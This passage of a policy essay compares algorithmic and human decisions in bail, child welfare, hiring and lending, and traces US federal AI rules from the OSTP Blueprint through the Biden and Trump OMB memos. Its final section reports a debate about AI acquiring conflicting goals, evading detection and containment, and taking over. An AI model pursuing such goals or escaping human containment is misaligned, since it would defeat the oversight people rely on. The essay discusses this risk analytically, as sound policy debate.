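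*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw a risk score in about half of some 1,900 bail hearings. The score, calculated from the defendant's age and criminal history, did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following its recommendations automatically would have led to more errors about missed court dates and violent crime, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have made the decisions worse.

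Kleinberg's algorithm was more sophisticated than the Wisconsin score, which is a simple formula, and this may explain part of the difference. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research in *Man and Machine* and found mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods and on how algorithms compare with people. They note that judges can use information missing from the data, such as signs of remorse, but that irrelevant factors such as fatigue can also influence them.

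In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers use a tool that scores reports of possible neglect or abuse, then decide which families to investigate. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and other universities compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports, in revised figures, that the tool alone would have selected 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children for investigation, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool selected 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

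Before the county introduced the tool, the gap was 7.8 points, so the workers seem to have kept the tool's disparity out of their decisions without reducing their own by much. The researchers first found the tool more accurate overall than the workers using it, but this reversed when the county supplied corrected data, and they no longer draw a conclusion either way. A later field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), found that giving child-protection workers access to an algorithm's scores reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

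Recent results on hiring are better for AI, though the direction of its bias varies. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models pairs of fictitious applicants who were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. The human benchmark came from an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, which called back applicants with white-sounding names 1.6 percentage points more often. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

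A three-point preference for Black applicants is also unequal treatment, and it's larger than the human bias against them. One of the newest models, GPT-5.4-mini, had no significant gap by race or sex. The models only answered yes or no about invented people, so we can't tell from the audit whether they chose good workers.

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, came closer to that question. They advertised real technology jobs and had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 recorded interviews. Men made up 59% of the people interviewed, 62.9% of the recruiters' top-scoring quarter and 48.1% of the tool's. The tool's shortlist also had more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters'.

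A year later, the researchers checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles. Applicants whose tool scores were one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. The tool's advantage was modest, as its scores explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job. Many other employers also screen applicants with AI, so the tool may partly have been predicting which applicants similar software would select.

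The recorded format also reduced the number of applicants before anyone scored the interviews. Only 40% of invited applicants completed a recorded interview, while 68% took part in a live one, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recording. It made little difference whether applicants expected a person or AI to score them, so the format seems to have put them off more than the AI did. An employer that looked only at the tool's shortlist would miss this loss of applicants.

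In the largest hiring experiment, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned applicants for real jobs to be interviewed by a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision. The main comparison covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job after 30 days. These applicants also reported half as much gender discrimination. This is good evidence for using AI to gather information about applicants, but it doesn't show that AI should make the hiring decision.

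The results for lending are less encouraging. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) had five language models act as loan officers and compared the interest rates they offered to applicants labelled Black or white. An earlier study of human credit decisions had found an unadjusted racial gap of 13.1 basis points, or 0.131 percentage points. With a simple prompt, three of the models had a gap at least that large. These included the Llama 3.1 models, although in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit a Llama 3.1 model favoured Black-sounding names more than any other model did. A model's bias in one task evidently does not reliably predict its bias in another.

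Castro was therefore right in 2019 that automated decisions aren't inherently worse than human ones. But an employer or lender can't assume that the product it is about to buy will make better decisions than its staff.

### Are the extra duties justified?

One reason to hold software to a stricter standard is its scale. A prejudiced recruiter can harm only the people whose applications he sees, while Workday's tools processed about 1.1 billion applications. Lobel quotes a 2022 bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which stated that automated decision programs can "exponentially amplify" errors and bias. Software's errors are also more uniform. Someone rejected by one unfair recruiter may meet a fairer one elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same model, the applicant may face the same mistake each time.

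Two other reasons concern what happens after a bad decision. Software can be hard to understand, although people also hide or misunderstand their own reasons. Its decisions can also be hard to appeal if staff don't know how it reached them or don't dare to override them.

The usual reply is that software is easier to test and correct than people are, which is true. Gao and colleagues could give every model the same 24,024 pairs of applicants, which nobody could do with a recruiter. A vendor that fixes a fault can also fix it for every customer at once. But these advantages depend on someone running the tests and repeating them when the model or the task changes. The reply therefore supports OSTP's request for testing and monitoring. It also fits Castro's second principle, since test results measure performance.

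Delay is a better objection to some of the other duties than to notice, which takes almost no time. Furman lists possible victims of slower AI development, including cancer patients waiting for new drugs and people in avoidable car crashes. In the worked example, 30 women miss out on selection in every hiring round that the recruiters handle while the employer is still consulting. Consultation can take months and may reveal little that a good test would miss, so it is the hardest of OSTP's procedures to defend for a tool that already beats the human baseline.

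The opt-out might also be cheaper than its critics fear. When Jabarian and Henkel let some applicants choose their interviewer, 80% chose the AI, according to Chicago Booth, so the employer would have needed human interviewers for only a fifth of them. Human review after a rejection may also be useful. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies in which such review improved applicants' opinion of the organisation, but warns that favourable reactions don't prove that a process is fair or accurate.

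A human alternative most helps people whom a system handles badly even though it works well on average. OSTP gives the example of remote exam software. A group representing disabled law students feared that the software was more likely to flag disabled people as suspicious because they needed longer breaks or used screen readers. A student flagged for taking a longer break needs a person who can understand why she took it.

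## What became of the Blueprint and of Castro's objections in federal policy?

In 2024 the Biden administration turned many of the Blueprint's recommendations into binding rules for federal agencies. The Trump administration replaced those rules in 2025 but kept most of the duties in them. It dropped the duties to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, to let them choose a human instead, and to reduce harmful bias even where it was lawful. These rules never applied to private companies' own use of AI. Policy has moved towards Castro's position since 2022, but this doesn't show that he influenced it.

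### Objections in Congress

Two House Republicans challenged the Blueprint in January 2023, on narrower grounds than Castro's. Frank Lucas, chair of the Science Committee, and James Comer, chair of the Oversight Committee, sent OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, 17 questions about it. Congress had told NIST in 2020 to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and NIST was about to publish it. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP's AI Bill of Rights*, Lucas and Comer thought the Blueprint duplicated this framework and conflicted with it, including on how to define AI. FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe ‘conflicting definitions’ in NIST AI framework* reported that they also preferred NIST's process, which had included workshops and several public drafts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had made a similar complaint about process in October 2022.

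The NIST and OSTP documents differed in scope. NIST defined an AI system as one that generates predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, while OSTP covered any computation that helps make a decision. Prabhakar replied that the documents "are not contradictory" because the Blueprint defines automated systems, not AI, according to FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends ‘conflicting’ AI frameworks released by Biden admin*. She was right about the wording, but a company trying to follow both still had to work out which of its products each one covered.

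Lucas and Comer shared Castro's concern for American leadership in AI. But they wanted a single set of federal guidelines, written by NIST, while he objected to federal guidelines as such.

### What Castro's centre told the Biden administration

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable. Hodan Omaar, by then a senior policy analyst at Castro's Center for Data Innovation, responded at once in *Biden Administration Should Avoid Pursuing Precautionary Rules for AI* (2023), writing that many proposals to regulate AI rested on "the false premise that AI is fundamentally dangerous".

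Omaar also signed the centre's formal comments, *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), which restate Castro's view of existing law more carefully. She argued that the obstacle to accountability was regulators' failure to make clear how their existing laws applied to AI, not the lack of an AI statute. She praised the Justice Department's civil rights division and three other agencies for a joint statement that did so, and asked other regulators to enforce their rules rigorously and look for gaps. Castro had said in 2022 that Americans needed no new rules, whereas Omaar accepted that there might be gaps and wanted any that were found to be filled with narrow rules for particular uses. She noted that regulators already treat a knife differently in a hospital, a kitchen and a factory.

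Some of Omaar's evidence supports OSTP's position more than Castro's. She cited research suggesting that hiring can get worse when many firms adopt the same screening tool, even if the tool is more accurate than human evaluators, because all the firms then make the same mistakes. She used this finding to warn against hastily imposing duties on individual companies. But it is also a reason to treat widely shared software differently from a single recruiter, which Castro discouraged when he objected to double standards.

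Omaar's other main example was a plan for school buses in Boston. In 2018 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed an algorithm that would have removed 50 of the city's 650 school buses and saved $5 million. It would also have let 54% of pupils in every major ethnic group start school between 8 and 9 a.m. Under officials' handmade timetable, 39% of white pupils and a smaller share of every other group started in that window. Parents protested and the district dropped the plan. Omaar attributed the protests more to the disruption than to the algorithm, since some young children would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30. She concluded that people may reject a system that would benefit them if officials do not explain why they are using it or leave enough room for recourse. OSTP had asked for both in the Blueprint.

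In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and an OSTP spokesperson told FedScoop that these built on the Blueprint. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Starting with Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023), Castro and Omaar called the agreement "heartening" and said that governments could write and revise such "soft law" much faster than statutes. Castro had rejected even voluntary guidelines nine months earlier, so he seems to have changed his mind. He could answer that he had objected to guidelines about civil liberties, while the commitments mostly concerned the safety and security of advanced models.

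In March 2024, NTIA called for more transparency, independent evaluations and consequences for companies that impose unacceptable risks or make unfounded claims, according to its fact sheet (NTIA, 2024). Independent evaluation was also one of OSTP's expectations. The Biden administration had not taken the centre's advice on audits. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Omaar objected that businesses should be hiring AI developers and engineers, not "more auditors and lawyers".

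### From white paper to binding rules

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered AI policy from research to national security. One section required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies operate, to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, including, where appropriate, practices "derived from" the Blueprint and NIST's framework. Friedler and Selbst (2025) trace how this happened in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*. Sorelle Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to OMB's rules, so she has an interest in showing that the Blueprint mattered. Data & Society, the institute that Janet Haven heads, had asked for much the same thing three months before the order in its *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information* (2023).

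Castro's centre welcomed the order. Omaar (2023), in *Executive Order on AI Steers the United States in the Right Direction*, praised its guidance for industry and its efforts to promote AI in education and health care. She had doubts about implementation because some of the standards Biden wanted, such as those for detecting AI-generated content, depended on unsolved research problems. Castro was less enthusiastic. "There's a huge gap between goals and reality throughout the EO," he told POLITICO, as quoted in ITIF's *White House Offers a New Strategy for AI* (2023). Neither comment mentions the Blueprint, although the order would soon make parts of it compulsory.

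OMB issued its final rules on 28 March 2024. The strictest applied to "rights-impacting" AI, meaning systems whose output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to important government services. Agencies had to adopt the minimum practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the system, unless they had a waiver or an extension. Friedler and Selbst found that OMB had copied some of the Blueprint's sentences on testing. Under both documents, testing should provide evidence that a system will work in its real-world context, and testers should consider the people who operate it as well as the technology.

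OMB's rules covered AI rather than every automated system, so they singled out AI more than OSTP had. But OMB defined AI broadly and held that no system was too simple to count, so the rules applied even to the basic statistical models that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to estimate patients' health risks. OMB mostly left out privacy, which it treated as an issue with any software. This was close to Castro's reasoning about AI myopia, though he wanted Congress to legislate on privacy.

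OMB also told agencies to show that AI suited a task better than the alternatives. Castro had little reason to object to comparing AI with what it replaces, but an agency that kept its existing process did not have to make the comparison.

### What Trump revoked and what he kept

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he declared it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave OMB 60 days to revise its rules. He could not leave agencies without rules, because laws Congress passed in 2020 and 2022 required OMB to issue guidance.

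OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the new rules on 3 April 2025. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) told agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles to AI while keeping strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. He merged the two earlier categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting, into one called "high-impact AI". The table compares the main duties, following Friedler and Selbst.

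| Duty of a federal agency | 2024 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Test the system before use | Yes | Yes |
| Assess its impact, with independent review | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor it in use | Yes | Yes |
| Train and oversee the staff who operate it | Yes | Yes |
| Provide a way to appeal | Yes | Yes |
| Consult the public | Where appropriate | Where appropriate |
| Stop using a system that does not comply | Yes | Yes |
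| Notify people whom a decision harms | Yes | No |
| Let people opt out in favour of a human | Yes | No |
| Reduce harmful bias even where it is lawful | Yes | No |

Castro would probably welcome some of the cuts, such as Vought's removal of the opt-out, which was the Blueprint's clearest double standard. But most of the surviving duties are also procedures, and they apply to AI but not to civil servants who make the same decisions without it. The administration wanted to speed up AI adoption, but still thought these extra procedures worth having when the government itself was the user. Vought also kept a version of the human baseline by requiring agencies to assess the expected benefits of AI against "existing agency processes".

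The removal of the notice requirement is harder to defend, because people can still appeal but may not know that AI was involved. In his District of Columbia testimony, Castro had suggested extending notice to human decisions. OMB instead removed the requirement for AI, which also treats human and AI decisions alike but leaves people less informed.

OMB also shortened its list of systems that agencies should presume to be high-impact, removing software that detects plagiarism or influences school admissions. OSTP had included plagiarism detectors among its examples of systems that the Blueprint covered.

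Friedler and Selbst are cautious about reading a motive into every cut. The memorandum shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700, and OMB may have dropped some passages because they repeated others. But the words "equity" and "bias" disappeared completely, so they think OMB narrowed the protections against discrimination on purpose. The new rules still call for agencies to look for effects that may break civil rights law, but the administration has taken a much narrower view of what that law forbids, as its retreat from disparate-impact enforcement shows.

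It is also unclear how much of what survived comes from the Blueprint. In 2020, Trump signed an order on trustworthy federal AI that Biden never revoked, and a few of the officials involved had worked under both presidents. In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the 2025 rules a "refinement and iteration" of the earlier ones.

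Castro's influence is even harder to see. Vought based his memorandum on Trump's orders and the two statutes, and Trump had his own political reasons for rejecting Biden's emphasis on equity. Policy moved toward Castro's position, but he may not have influenced the change.

### A national strategy and the fight over state laws

In 2022, Castro asked for a national strategy to speed up AI development and adoption. The White House published an AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Bracewell's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan is close to what Castro wanted, at least in its aims.

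In December 2025 Trump turned to state AI laws, signing Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those the administration considers harmful to innovation. The order also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states that keep such laws, according to GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*. Because an executive order can't displace a state statute, Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal framework that would do so through Congress, with exceptions for some subjects, including child safety.

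Displacing state law in this way is called preemption, and supporters in Congress had already tried and failed to enact it. Mollenkamp reported in *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* that a leader of the White House's AI strategy gave House lawmakers few details when they asked what the administration would propose. In March 2026, the White House published its recommendations, which included preemption.

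Preemption fits part of Castro's argument because it could remove state laws like the District of Columbia bill he testified against, which applied to algorithms but not to people. But he also argued that Americans could rely on existing law, and some of that law is state law. Workday, for example, must answer claims under both California and federal law. A federal statute that displaced only AI-specific rules would not affect such claims. If Congress also shielded AI from general state laws against discrimination, employers could escape liability by using software, and preemption would conflict with Castro's principle of equal treatment for algorithms and people.

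Trump's approach became less consistent in 2026, when he signed an order allowing AI companies to volunteer for more government oversight. The Atlantic, quoted in The Week's *Where does the Trump administration really stand on AI?*, called the order "relatively toothless", since most major companies had already agreed to let the government test their models. The order is still the kind of soft law that Castro praised in 2023.

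### Talent, China and the missing privacy law

Castro warned in 2022 that official criticism of AI would discourage graduates from entering the field and help China. Stanford University's AI Index estimates that private investment in American AI companies still rose from $47.4 billion in 2022 to $109.1 billion in 2024, and from about three and a half times China's total to nearly twelve times. These figures don't measure where graduates chose to work, and investment might have grown even faster without the Blueprint. But OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after the Blueprint came out, and the excitement that followed probably mattered far more to investors and graduates than anything OSTP had written.

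Congress did not pass the comprehensive data protection law that Castro demanded. The leading bill in October 2022 was the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which a House committee had approved by 53 votes to 2 that July. It never reached a vote of the full House and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. A successor, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, also failed.

The 2022 bill's section on algorithms would have banned the use of personal data in ways that discriminate by race, sex, disability and certain other characteristics. Large companies whose algorithms posed a consequential risk of harm would have had to assess them and send the results to the Federal Trade Commission. Developers would also have had to evaluate some algorithms before deployment. The bill closest to passing would therefore have given Castro the privacy law he wanted, but also some of the algorithmic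 rules he opposed, which would have been binding, unlike those in the Blueprint.

### From biased algorithms to extinction

By late 2023 much of the debate in Washington had moved from hiring and lending to the possibility that AI might destroy humanity. The Senate held a forum on the subject on 6 December 2023. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) compared these fears to earlier worries that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. She did not dismiss the risk, however, and proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to develop tests for human-level AI and prepare a plan for its arrival.

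Castro addressed the risk of human extinction on 16 September 2026 in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about extinction, and a colleague had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Castro replied that there is "no empirical basis" for any such number, because AI has never caused human extinction and no model converts today's capabilities into a probability. For it to happen, he wrote, AI would have to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with ours, and gain enough autonomy and resources to act on them. People would have to fail to detect or contain it, and it would then have to overcome every remaining obstacle. He acknowledged that researchers have demonstrated parts of this sequence in controlled settings, but saw little evidence that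 the whole sequence will occur.

He also argued that better AI could help with safety, for example by finding software vulnerabilities or testing safeguards, and that holding it back would limit this help. This is his strongest point against a pause, though it depends on researchers building the safeguards before they need them.

Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against this view in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023). He said that we should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI, and that the approach of the past fifty years would not work for it. His objection applies to Castro's use of past scares, including the collider. Physicists had a specific reason to think the collider was safe, because cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth with even more energy for billions of years, but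 nobody has a comparable record of machines more capable than people.

Castro's chain of five assumptions is also less reassuring than it looks. If each step had a 63% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would have about a 10% chance. Those odds are invented, and Castro could reasonably think that some steps are much less likely. But a confident estimate of 0.1% would have no more empirical basis than one of 10%.

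His practical recommendations are more moderate than his argument might suggest. He wants governments and companies to test dangerous capabilities, improve containment and monitoring, and study how to align AI with its designers' goals. Two months later, he applied this view to Congress in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*. He warned against an alliance of progressives and populist conservatives that might support pauses in AI development, moratoriums on data centres and heavy taxes on AI companies, though he granted that some of its proposals "may address legitimate concerns". He preferred a coalition that would promote AI in health care, education and manufacturing, make data centres pay their fair share of electricity costs, and spend more federal money on safety research.

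He also wanted that coalition to support the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a federal body at NIST. Although he once objected to guidelines devoted to algorithms, he had already asked in January 2022, before the Blueprint existed, for more public testing by NIST.
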